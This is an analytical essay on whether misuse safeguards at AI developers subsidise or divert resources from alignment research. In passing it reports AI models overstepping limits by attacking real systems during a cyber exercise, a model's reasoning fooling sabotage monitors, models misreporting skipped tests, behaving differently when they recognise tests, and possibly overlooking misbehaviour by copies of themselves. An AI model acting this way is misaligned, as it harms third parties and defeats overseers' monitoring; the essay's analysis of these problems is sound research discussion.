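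### Why product budgets pay for cheaper detectors

A developer that checks every customer request pays for each check. Suppose it spends $100 million a year on computing to answer customers. Classifiers that add 23.7% to that bill would cost another $23.7 million, and a system that adds 1% would cost $1 million. At the $1 million per employee assumed earlier, the difference would pay for 22 researchers. A product manager who doesn't care about misalignment can still justify research into cheaper checks by the money it would save.

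Customers also affect what the researchers try to improve. When choosing their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because unnecessary refusals annoy customers and attacks are rare.

A company watching its own models for misbehaviour might choose a different threshold, because a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but does not turn a customer away. One of Anthropic's internal monitors flagged 1.2% of the traffic it checked, 24 times the share of customer traffic that the 2026 classifiers flagged. Alignment researchers can use the same kind of probe, but with a threshold chosen for their own purpose.

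The ideas behind these products came partly from alignment and interpretability research. Kramár and colleagues trace probes to a 2016 method for studying what information a neural network contains. The written rules in Anthropic's classifiers come from Constitutional AI, which the company had already used to train Claude's behaviour. Product teams then paid to make the methods cheap and reliable enough for heavy use.

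### What developers have reused

The table shows the best evidence of each tool's use on misaligned models. For Clio, the evidence is of its use on a related question about models.

| Tool | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Tested on records of real incidents |
| Probes | Research on detecting deception, and a stated intention |
| Logging and review | In use inside Anthropic, with a similar design |
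| Usage analysis (Clio) | Used to study model welfare |
| Attack testing | Used on Anthropic's internal monitors |
| Incident response | Used after models attacked real systems |
| Experience of running detectors at scale | Stated intention |

The classifier test concerns the incidents that Anthropic examined in its 2026 alignment assessment. The company's models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped once it identified them as real.

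The models ran without the cybersecurity classifiers that customers' versions have, as is standard in such exercises. Anthropic later found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents. The classifiers can work in both cases because malicious code looks much the same whether a criminal asked for it or the model chose to write it. But some newer monitors that Anthropic designed to detect sabotage and recklessness missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation.

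Anthropic could not simply have switched on a classifier that blocks attacks, because it would presumably also have blocked the practice attacks that the exercise called for. Cybersecurity classifiers would also miss misbehaviour that doesn't resemble hacking, such as a model skipping half its tests and reporting that they all passed.

There is less evidence that probes built against misuse also help against misalignment. Kramár and colleagues cite research in which probes detected a model's deceptive intent, so the technique can apply to misalignment. Sharma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers could adapt the classifiers' rules to misalignment and use the resulting examples to train probes. Neither paper shows a developer converting a working misuse probe to detect misalignment. The improvements for long inputs could be especially useful, because an AI agent that works for hours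 produces a very long record. In the cybersecurity incidents, each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic already uses logging and review against both misuse and misalignment. Its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a system that checks employees' use of Claude for signs that the model is misbehaving. Automated monitors flag suspicious work, software filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest, and researchers read the most worrying cases each week. The Safeguards team follows similar steps to monitor customers' accounts. The two systems may have developed independently, since any team with too much text to read would probably filter and summarise it.

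Clio is Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in large numbers of conversations without having people read them. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). For ordinary research, Clio discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, and a model removes any descriptions that still contain private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio correctly sorted 94% of nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers already knew.

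These privacy measures are imperfect, and *CLIOPATRA*, a 2026 paper, studies how to extract private information from Clio's results. According to the paper, the final check is a model that scores each group's description from 1 to 5 for privacy. Anthropic removes some of the protections for safety investigations, so that a few authorised staff can trace a suspicious group back to individual accounts.

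The safeguards staff used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. They also used it to find groups of conversations where their classifiers disagreed with a separate model's judgment. The classifiers had raised false alarms on job applications and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, and had missed violations in translations of explicit material. After Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, the staff used Clio to look for problems nobody had predicted.

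That last use is the closest to alignment work, because an unexpected problem might come from the model as well as the customer. Clio could, for instance, group thousands of conversations in which a model claimed to have finished work it had not done. The documented reuse, however, was in Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview's welfare, according to *Clio*, an entry in a third-party index of that model's system card. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't find a single case of extreme misuse, and it would also miss a single catastrophic decision by a model.

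The method of attack testing has clearly carried over from misuse to misalignment. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get misaligned behaviour past Anthropic's internal monitors and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The tester had to imitate a misbehaving model, whereas the HackerOne participants only had to act like malicious customers.

Anthropic also investigated its own models much as it might investigate a customer's attack. After finding the fourth cybersecurity incident, it searched roughly 481 million records. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. The same kind of two-stage filter makes classifiers affordable, though Anthropic does not attribute the search method to its Safeguards team.

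The best evidence that experience of running detectors at scale also helps against misalignment is a stated intention in Anthropic's announcement of its Safeguards Research Team. A fault in the 2025 tests suggests why that experience could matter. The classifier worked, but a software error in the system around it meant participants could receive up to 128 tokens after it had flagged an answer. In the 2026 incidents, too, a setup mistake gave the models access they should not have had. People who have run a detector on live traffic may be more likely to check for such faults.

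### Where transfer fails

Misuse safeguards protect a model from its users, but a developer can't assume that a misaligned model will cooperate with its safeguards. This weakens one argument for probes. Anthropic considers probes harder to fool because an attacker can choose the words that go into Claude but has much less control over its internal activity. A misaligned model, however, produces that activity itself. Nobody has shown that current models can hide their aims from a probe at will, but a probe's resistance to human jailbreakers isn't evidence that they can't.

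Developers also use models to monitor other models. A classifier based on Claude has no obvious reason to help a stranger make a weapon, but a misaligned Claude might overlook misbehaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading records themselves, choosing many of them without using a model's scores, and found no sign of deliberate tampering.

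Developers have far fewer examples of misalignment than of misuse to train detectors on. A developer can generate thousands of questions about nerve agents, and experts can usually agree on which ones are dangerous. Anthropic's search of 481 million records found only four serious incidents. Researchers therefore train models to misbehave on purpose, or ask a model to play a misaligned character. Nobody knows how closely these substitutes resemble real misalignment, so detectors that work on them may fail on real cases.

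Labelling is also harder, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on what the user authorised. Deleting a company's records is correct if the customer asked for it but disastrous if the model misunderstood the request. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. A reviewer would have needed both the instructions and the commands to see what had gone wrong.

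Artificial examples are still useful for finding gaps. Anthropic tested its audit methods on three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company's work. The automated auditor identified only one, and a person caught the other two by reading the conversations the auditor had scored as most concerning. In a later exercise, the full audit missed a model that inserted faults into code only under particular conditions, though Anthropic's routine monitoring detected the behaviour.

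A misaligned model that suspects it is being tested could also behave well until the test is over. A misuse classifier doesn't have this problem, because it scores a request the same way whether it comes from a hired attacker or a real one. Anthropic calls models' ability to recognise tests a key challenge for its alignment assessments, and its researchers have tried suppressing the internal patterns linked to it. This modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception.

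The company relies more on records of its employees' real work with a model, where there is no test for the model to recognise. But employees rarely put a model in the extreme situations where it might do the most harm, so the records cover few of them.

The cybersecurity incidents also show the opposite difficulty, because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the real internet was a simulation. When Anthropic recreated its situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't establish what they would do on the real internet.

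Detection also does not tell developers how to train a model with better aims. When a misuse classifier catches a request for ransomware, the system can block the answer, and nothing more is needed. Blocking a misaligned action prevents that one harm but leaves the model unchanged. The Claude 4 models were the first that Anthropic assessed for alignment while still training them. The assessment found that they sometimes took badly misaligned actions in fictional dilemmas, but Anthropic says the cause was not clear at first.

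Anthropic had the same trouble after the cybersecurity incidents, when it searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The model had a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing the task. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced this habit on a new test. Researchers had to be able to detect biased reasoning to measure the improvement, but the improvement came from the added training.

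## Whether safeguards budgets subsidise alignment research

The safeguards budget subsidises alignment research only if it bears costs that safeguards alone would not have caused. An alignment team saves money by reusing a classifier or a probe, but this is not a subsidy, because the safeguards staff would have built the tool anyway. No major AI developer appears to have published the figures that would show whether a subsidy exists, so the case for one rests on indirect evidence.

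### How economists test for a cross-subsidy

The economist Gerald Faulhaber set out the standard test for cross-subsidy in a 1975 paper on how public enterprises price their services. If a post office delivers letters and parcels with the same vans, for example, a regulator may want to know whether letter customers are paying for the parcels. The test compares each service's revenue with two costs. The incremental cost is what the company would save by dropping only that service, and the stand-alone cost is what the service would cost if it shared nothing with the others. A service receives a subsidy if its revenue is below its incremental cost, and provides one if its revenue is above its stand-alone cost.

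Alignment research has no customers, so inside an AI developer an activity "pays" only in the sense that the company charges a share of the total cost to its budget. Suppose safeguards would cost 100 alone and alignment would cost 60 alone, but together they cost 130 because they share tools worth 30. Dropping alignment would then save 30, and dropping safeguards would save 70.

| Charged to safeguards | Charged to alignment | Result |
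|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | Alignment saves 30; no subsidy |
| 85 | 45 | Each saves 15; no subsidy |
| 120 | 10 | Safeguards subsidise alignment by 20 |
| 50 | 80 | Alignment subsidises safeguards by 20 |

Suppose that safeguards work would cost 100 on its own and shares a bill with alignment research. If the safeguards budget contributes 100, it does not subsidise alignment, because the alignment budget covers all the costs that alignment adds. If the safeguards budget contributes 120, it subsidises alignment by 20. Alignment can also subsidise safeguards. Some of the ideas behind today's misuse classifiers came from alignment and interpretability research, and if research budgets paid for work that only the product needed, alignment was subsidising safeguards.

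Either cost can reveal a subsidy if the charges add up to the full bill. *Maximizing US Postal Service Profits from Competitive Products* points out that the test needs more care when the Postal Service does not break even, and AI developers have often lost money too. If safeguards pay 100, alignment pays 10 and investors cover the remaining 20, then investors, rather than safeguards, are subsidising alignment.

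Faulhaber (2005), in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, complains that people often misunderstand and misapply both tests. When there are several services, they need to be tested in groups as well as one at a time. Suppose two alignment teams share equipment that costs 20, and each adds 10 of its own costs. Dropping one team saves only 10, because the other still needs the equipment, so a charge of 15 to each team looks sufficient. Dropping both would save 40, but together they pay only 30. A company could therefore truthfully report that neither team receives a subsidy, even though the two together do.

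### Crowding out within a fixed budget

Now suppose managers fix the whole safety budget at 130. At the start, 30 goes to shared tools, 70 to the safeguards team's own work and 30 to the alignment team's own work. The managers then decide to expand safeguards because of a serious jailbreak.

| | Shared tools | Safeguards' own work | Alignment's own work | Tools and work available to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
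| At the start | 30 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| Safeguards grow by 15 | 30 | 85 | 15 | 45 |
| Safeguards grow by 30 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Safeguards grow by 15, including 5 for better shared tools | 35 | 80 | 15 | 50 |

If safeguards grow by 30, the alignment team still has access to good tools but has nobody left to use them. Spending some of the increase on shared tools reduces the loss. To avoid the loss entirely, the company would have to spend the whole increase on tools that alignment researchers needed as much as their own work.

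This result depends on a fixed budget, and a shortage of cash probably doesn't limit Anthropic's. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, out of $141.1 billion raised. Computing power and experienced researchers are harder to obtain quickly than cash. Managers might still set one limit for all safety work, but the companies have not said whether they do.

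Alignment also competes with activities outside safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Moving computing power from capability research to safety gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also delays better service for customers. In the model, it is therefore better to take computing power from customers now if they would gain a lot from the finished technology, and to take some from capability research as well if they would gain less.

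In Gan's main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These numbers depend heavily on assumptions about how much safety research achieves. The model also includes a regulator that limits how much service customers lose, and no real developer faces one. But it shows that a safeguards team can grow without shrinking alignment research if managers are willing to take the resources from elsewhere.

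### Money

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In a survey for the index, it asked companies to list their technical safety teams, distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff in each team. This is much of the information that the test requires.

Asked about staffing in a published survey, Anthropic listed alignment, interpretability, its Frontier Red Team and safeguards together, without giving numbers. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, also without numbers. The survey shows no answer from Google DeepMind. Even complete answers would have given only headcounts, and testing for a subsidy also requires knowing which budget pays for the staff.

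The Chinese developer Z.ai reported more than ten technical staff in a Safety Center that works on product safety, including jailbreak prevention and classifiers. The index's reviewers gave Z.ai an F for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI systems. This is slight evidence, from one small team at one company, that a developer can build misuse safeguards without building up much alignment research.

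### Computing power

Anthropic has published one relevant figure, an estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13–20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers disclose how they allocate computing power.

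Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, and the July week's six percent was typical, safety work used about $300 million of computing in three months. That is more than the $200 million assumed earlier for a safeguards team's staff for a whole year. Who pays for alignment research's computing may therefore matter more than who pays its salaries.

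But EconoTimes does not specify what Anthropic includes in the 6% of research computing that goes to safety. Running classifiers on customer requests is probably excluded, as a cost of serving customers, but research on making those classifiers cheaper to run could be included. If that research took half of the 6%, only 3% of research computing would be left for all other safety work, including alignment.

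*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a disclosure that would separate some of these uses. In its invented example, safeguard classifiers take 4% of a company's computing power, research that does not advance capabilities takes another 4%, and capability research takes 64%. The company would also record what each monitoring program monitored, so an auditor could distinguish checks on customers from checks on the company's own models. Alignment research would still be hard to measure, because Dean and Larsen count any research that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The safety figures would therefore exclude research on a training method that made a model both more honest and more useful.

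OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published comparable estimates. OpenAI did not give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, even though its sales were growing, which shows that product income does not automatically reach alignment researchers. Savings from cheaper classifiers do not automatically reach them either. A manager who frees up thousands of chips can give them to alignment researchers, but customers and capability researchers want them too.

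### Data and access to deployed models

Safeguards teams need records of how customers use a model, and alignment researchers can study some of the same records for mistakes and deception by the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it researches ways to find unknown kinds of misalignment in real-world use, so its alignment research benefits from having a product. But the safeguards budget doesn't necessarily pay for the data, since a company without a safeguards team would presumably still keep some records to fix faults and improve its models. The safeguards budget would subsidise alignment research only if it paid to collect or store more records than the safeguards team needed.

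The evidence from Anthropic is thinner. In April 2026, the company announced that it had finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. The announcement does not mention alignment researchers, though they might get more to study if Anthropic keeps more records as a result of the report. Google DeepMind has put misuse probes into Gemini but has not publicly described using the resulting records in alignment research.

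Companies can also collect useful data without monitoring customers. OpenAI monitors all its standard internal coding agents with a system that reads each agent's full history, including its reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may go against what the user wanted. These records come from its own programmers' use of the agents, so alignment researchers would still have them if the company stopped monitoring customers for misuse.

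### Jobs that cover both problems

Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which planned to work on both misuse and misalignment, is the most likely place to find a real subsidy. If each of its ten original members costs $1 million a year, the safeguards budget covers them all, and they spend a quarter of their time on misalignment, then that budget funds $2.5 million of misalignment research a year.

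Whether this is a subsidy depends on how many people the safeguards team would have hired without the misalignment research. If seven or eight would have been enough, the safeguards budget is paying for more staff than safeguards work needs. If the company would have needed all ten anyway, perhaps to have enough experts available during a launch, the misalignment work fills time the safeguards budget had already paid for, which makes it a saving for alignment rather than a subsidy.

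The team also planned to work with the Anthropic Fellows Program and to run projects through MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. Some of the people trained this way could later do alignment research elsewhere. Any subsidy would then help the wider field and would not appear in Anthropic's alignment budget.

OpenAI's Safety Systems group contains teams that study misaligned models, so money approved for launching products could also be paying for alignment research. This is hard to check because the company's survey answer lists the teams under Safety Systems and Alignment together. Google DeepMind's published strategy does not show how individual researchers divide their time or which budget pays them.

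### Reputation and hiring

A company known for preventing harm may find it easier to recruit alignment researchers, who might even accept lower pay. In Faulhaber's terms, that would usually be a saving, because safeguards would cost the same even if they did not help recruitment. It would become a subsidy if the company charged the safeguards budget for something safeguards did not need, such as a large public jailbreak contest held mainly to impress applicants.

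None of the three companies has published evidence that safeguards help it recruit alignment researchers. Alignment research could also help a company recruit for its safeguards team, if engineers join because they admire its alignment papers. Safeguards can harm a company's reputation if researchers see them as a way to justify releasing a dangerous model.

The table lists the internal figures that would help to settle each question.

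| Possible subsidy | Missing figures |
|---|---|
| Money | What safeguards would cost without an alignment team, and what the company charges to their budget |
| Computing power | How much safety computing goes to alignment, and which budget pays for it |
| Data | The cost of records that safeguards do not need, and how often alignment researchers use them |
| Jobs covering both problems | Hours spent on each problem, and how many people safeguards would employ anyway |
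| Reputation | How many alignment researchers accept job offers, at what pay and for what reasons |

### Founders, investors and general revenue

Alignment research might exist at these companies even without safeguards teams. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it began as a safety research lab, and it published research before it had much to sell. Parekh puts its 2023 revenue at $41 million, and Josh You puts its computing bill that year at $433 million. Revenue could have covered less than a tenth of that bill, even if none of it went to salaries. Investors therefore paid for most of Anthropic's early work, including its alignment research.

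By 2026, revenue could cover much more of Anthropic's costs. The company spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. It had an operating loss again in the third quarter. Customers could therefore have paid for an alignment project in June, and investors for part of the same project in September.

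It is more accurate to credit any subsidy for alignment research to Anthropic's product as a whole than to safeguards, which are one of the product's costs. Supporters of the subsidy claim could reply that Anthropic needs safeguards to release its best models, and that without those releases it would have little revenue to spend on research. But it also needs chips, electricity and the people who train the models, and crediting each of these with all the revenue would count the same money several times.

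Anthropic's founders can also keep paying for alignment if they believe in it. Anthropic says a company controlled by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If he is right, alignment funding at Anthropic depends heavily on what the founders want.

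When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it argued that responsible developers who stopped alone would lose their ability to do safety research. This is somewhat persuasive for research that needs the most capable models and enormous computing power. But the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its models, and it leaves out research by nonprofits such as METR, which do not need to sell a model.

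OpenAI has another source of money in its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which has committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society from the risks of AI. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with some of it going to independent testing and basic safety research. OpenAI's survey answer does not specify what share will go to safety research or whether any will reach the company's own alignment team. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose advertising business made large profits long before Gemini existed, so Alphabet could fund alignment research without any income from AI models.

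The clearest test would be to cut a company's safeguards budget, keep its sales the same and see whether alignment research shrank, but nobody has observed anything close to this. For now, Anthropic's financial history suggests that investors and general revenue fund most alignment research. Any small subsidy from safeguards would most likely come through jobs that cover both misuse and alignment.

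### The July 2026 safety grades

If safeguards spending greatly helped alignment, companies that prevent present harm well might also be better prepared for dangerous future systems. The Future of Life Institute published grades for both in July 2026. A panel of seven experts judged evidence the institute had gathered up to 3 June, before Fable 5 came out.

| Developer | Current harms | Existential safety |
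|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |

Anthropic's grade in the index was higher than OpenAI's for current harms but no higher for existential safety. This is weak evidence against the idea that safeguards spending strongly benefits alignment research, because the grades don't measure budgets or staff. The current harms grade covers watermarks, privacy and military work as well as resistance to misuse, and the existential safety grade covers company strategy and support for outside researchers as well as alignment research. The index even mentions Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a misuse safeguard, as a constructive step towards existential safety.

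The gap between the two grades does not show that companies neglect alignment either. The reviewers graded companies against a fixed standard, not against one another, and alignment is the harder problem. Developers already have methods that block most attempts at misuse, and they can test them against real attackers, but nobody has shown how to control a system much more capable than people. A company could therefore spend more on alignment than on safeguards and still get a D. All nine companies got a D+ or lower for existential safety, including the three that the reviewers credited with substantial research.

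## Whether safeguards work draws researchers away from alignment

Safeguards work can draw people away from alignment research only if they could have done either job. These are mainly machine-learning researchers and engineers, and no public data show how many of those on safeguards teams would otherwise have worked on alignment.

### Who could do either job

An analyst who has spent ten years investigating payment fraud would need long retraining before running experiments on how models learn to deceive. So would most of the weapons specialists in Constantin's *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (2026), a report on Anthropic's recruitment in July. A toxicologist who takes a safeguards job may leave a gap at a university or government laboratory, but probably not on an alignment team.

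Machine-learning staff have more choice. Dave Orr, who leads Anthropic's Safeguards team and used to work on safety at Google DeepMind, advertised for them in 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum that many alignment researchers read. His post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, listed a strong background in machine learning research or applied work as a requirement, but not experience in safety. Many such people would otherwise have worked on advertising systems or on making models more capable, so hiring them adds to the number of people working on safety. But some of the forum's readers were presumably choosing between safeguards and alignment.

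Alignment is a small field, so even a minority of a safeguards team could matter to it. If a quarter of the hypothetical 200-person team worked on machine learning, those 50 people would outnumber the 40 technical safety researchers that an outside count found at Anthropic in 2025.

### Where graduates of safety training programmes go

Graduates of MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, are among the people best placed to choose between safeguards and alignment work. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of survey respondents said they were working on alignment or control, or doing alignment research independently. (Control means preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned.) The survey had 72 respondents, 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. The true share among all those alumni could be anywhere from about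 36%, if no non-respondents were doing such work, to about 90%, if all of them were.

A survey from late 2025 reports how many graduates worked at "frontier labs", the developers of the most advanced models. MATS gives figures for nine groups of graduates, which together imply that about 86 of 106 respondents worked at one. But the analysis does not define a frontier lab, and its tables give higher shares for AI safety organisations than its written summary does. In the most recent group, the reported shares are 100% at a frontier lab and 94% at an AI safety organisation, so the categories must overlap almost completely. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and successful graduates were probably more willing to do so. These figures therefore can't show how many graduates join the large developers or which teams they join.

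An earlier group had much less success. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found that most of its scholars wanted to join a frontier lab, but found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded. By December 2024, a third were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a PhD and 17% had no job. This group faced a shortage of jobs. If an alignment team has several good applicants for each vacancy, a graduate who joins a safeguards team leaves the alignment job to another applicant, and alignment research loses only the difference in ability between the two.

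Beginners are still plentiful. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, which made about 120 offers. Experienced researchers are harder to replace. Someone who has spent five years studying how models conceal information may be the only person on a team who can tell whether a surprising result is real, and a new graduate can't take over that work in a month.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 people from several programmes. Its author estimated that about 4.5% of them worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. That figure excludes everyone on the safety teams, whether they work on safeguards or alignment. The data include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and the author relied partly on personal judgment to decide who works in AI safety.

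None of these sources separates safeguards work from alignment work. To measure how much safeguards work draws researchers away from alignment, a survey would have to ask each person on a safeguards team what job they would otherwise have taken. Alignment loses a researcher only if that job would have been in alignment rather than, say, at a bank, and the loss is small if the next-best candidate was nearly as good.

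Training programmes can also bring more people into misuse work. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a new track in biosecurity, which could attract biologists who would never have applied to study alignment. The track need not have taken places from alignment, because MATS was moving to three fellowships a year to train more people.

### The staff transfer before Fable 5

The clearest case of safeguards work drawing staff from other teams happened at Anthropic. In the month before it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the company moved staff from "various teams" to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It could hardly have doubled the group that quickly by hiring, because new staff take time to find and must then learn the company's systems.

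Anthropic has not said how many people moved, which teams they left or whether they returned, so the effect on alignment could have been anywhere from nothing to a serious loss. Suppose the group grew from 20 people to 40. If all 20 newcomers came from teams that build products or train more capable models, alignment lost nobody. If a quarter of them were alignment researchers, alignment lost five people. That would be an eighth of the 40 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count, or about 5% of the 106 there would have been if their number had grown with the company.

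Many of the people who worked on Fable 5's safeguards may have come from teams other than alignment. The security drive in April drew on product engineers and on researchers who had been training new models, and some of them may have worked on the safeguards too. But with the launch only weeks away, alignment researchers who already knew how to build probes would have been an obvious choice.

The amount of alignment work lost depends as much on how long researchers stayed in safeguards as on how many moved. If five researchers leave for one month, alignment loses five person-months of work, but if they never return, it loses 60 person-months every year. The suspension three days after the launch created more safeguards work, so some of the transferred staff were probably still doing it at the end of June.

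Some of the work that followed has no end date. Anthropic promised to set up dedicated teams for security research that it and the US government both consider important, and to share its expertise in testing safeguards with the government. It could hire for these jobs, but people who already understand the models would be useful immediately.

Emergencies can also draw people towards alignment. In August, Anthropic attributed its models' attacks on real systems to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. It announced changes to its security and alignment work. The company had already described both alignment problems in documents published with earlier models, but they seem to have become more urgent once they caused visible damage. This suggests that managers respond to whatever has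 just gone wrong, whether or not it involves misuse.

### Why measurable work attracts effort

Managers can neglect alignment even if they think it is important. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in a 1991 paper how this can happen when employees have several tasks. If an employer can measure only one task and rewards it, employees put more effort into that task and less into the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging pupils to think for themselves.

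A simplified version of their model shows the effect. Suppose a researcher puts effort s into safeguards and effort a into alignment. Each unit of effort on either task brings the researcher a benefit m, such as interest or a sense of purpose. The company can measure safeguards work, so it adds a reward b for each unit of that. The researcher's overall payoff is:

payoff = (m + b)s + ma − ½s² − ½a² − ksa

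The two squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last. The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how much effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. As long as neither amount falls below zero, the researcher does best by choosing:

s = (m + b − km) / (1 − k²)

a = (m − k(m + b)) / (1 − k²)

The table uses m = 9 and k = 0.5.

| Reward for safeguards (b) | Effort on safeguards (s) | Effort on alignment (a) | Total effort |
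|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Each increase of 3 in the reward adds 4 units of safeguards work and removes 2 units of alignment work. Total work rises, so someone who saw only the total would think the reward was working. If a unit of alignment work is worth more than twice as much to the company as a unit of safeguards work, even a very small reward does more harm than good. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to offer no bonus when an important part of the job can't be measured. Their full model also allows for luck in the measurements, which gives employers another reason to keep bonuses small.

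A safeguards team can count jailbreaks and false alarms, and others can see whether it met its target before a launch. An alignment researcher might spend a year testing a method for telling whether a model is hiding its aims, then report that it does not work. That result could save other researchers a year, but a manager may think the work made little progress.

A promotion, more computing power or the chief executive's attention would have the same effect as money. No developer has published how it rewards the two kinds of work, so the model is a reason to expect safeguards work to draw researchers away from alignment, but not evidence of how strong the effect is. Many alignment researchers chose the field because they fear what misaligned models could do, and a moderate reward may not persuade them to leave it.

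Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. In the example, this is like setting k to zero, so effort on alignment stays at 9 however large the reward for safeguards becomes. AI developers already do this to some extent by having separate alignment teams. But a manager who can reassign people still has to divide a staff of 40 between the two kinds of work, just as a researcher has to divide a working week. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people to the work with a deadline even though it had separate teams.

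### Whether automation would free people or deepen the bias

Some alignment failures can now be measured about as easily as jailbreaks, and AI agents have become good at reducing them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude agents up to 48 hours to reduce one failure at a time in small open models. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth), power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks.

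Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests by how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed. For example, a model that rose from 40% to 70% on a test had closed half the gap. A method scored above zero overall only if it improved results on every test, and the program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best method for each failure also improved results on a further test that the agents had never seen.

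Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. These ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found something better for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, the agents cost little to run. Each cost about $4 an hour, so five working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors used for training. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200.

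Orr has remarked elsewhere that many results from small models fail on large ones. Chen and colleagues partly answered this concern by testing methods on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. The audit covered the same ten failures, so it provides little evidence about other problems.

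Choosing what to study is harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had given clear preferences. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the paper estimates that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points, and almost all the scores were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

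Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, scoring 69%, which implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. This might be fairly easy to correct. One reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance before discussing the proposals, so a model that disagrees with them is not always wrong.

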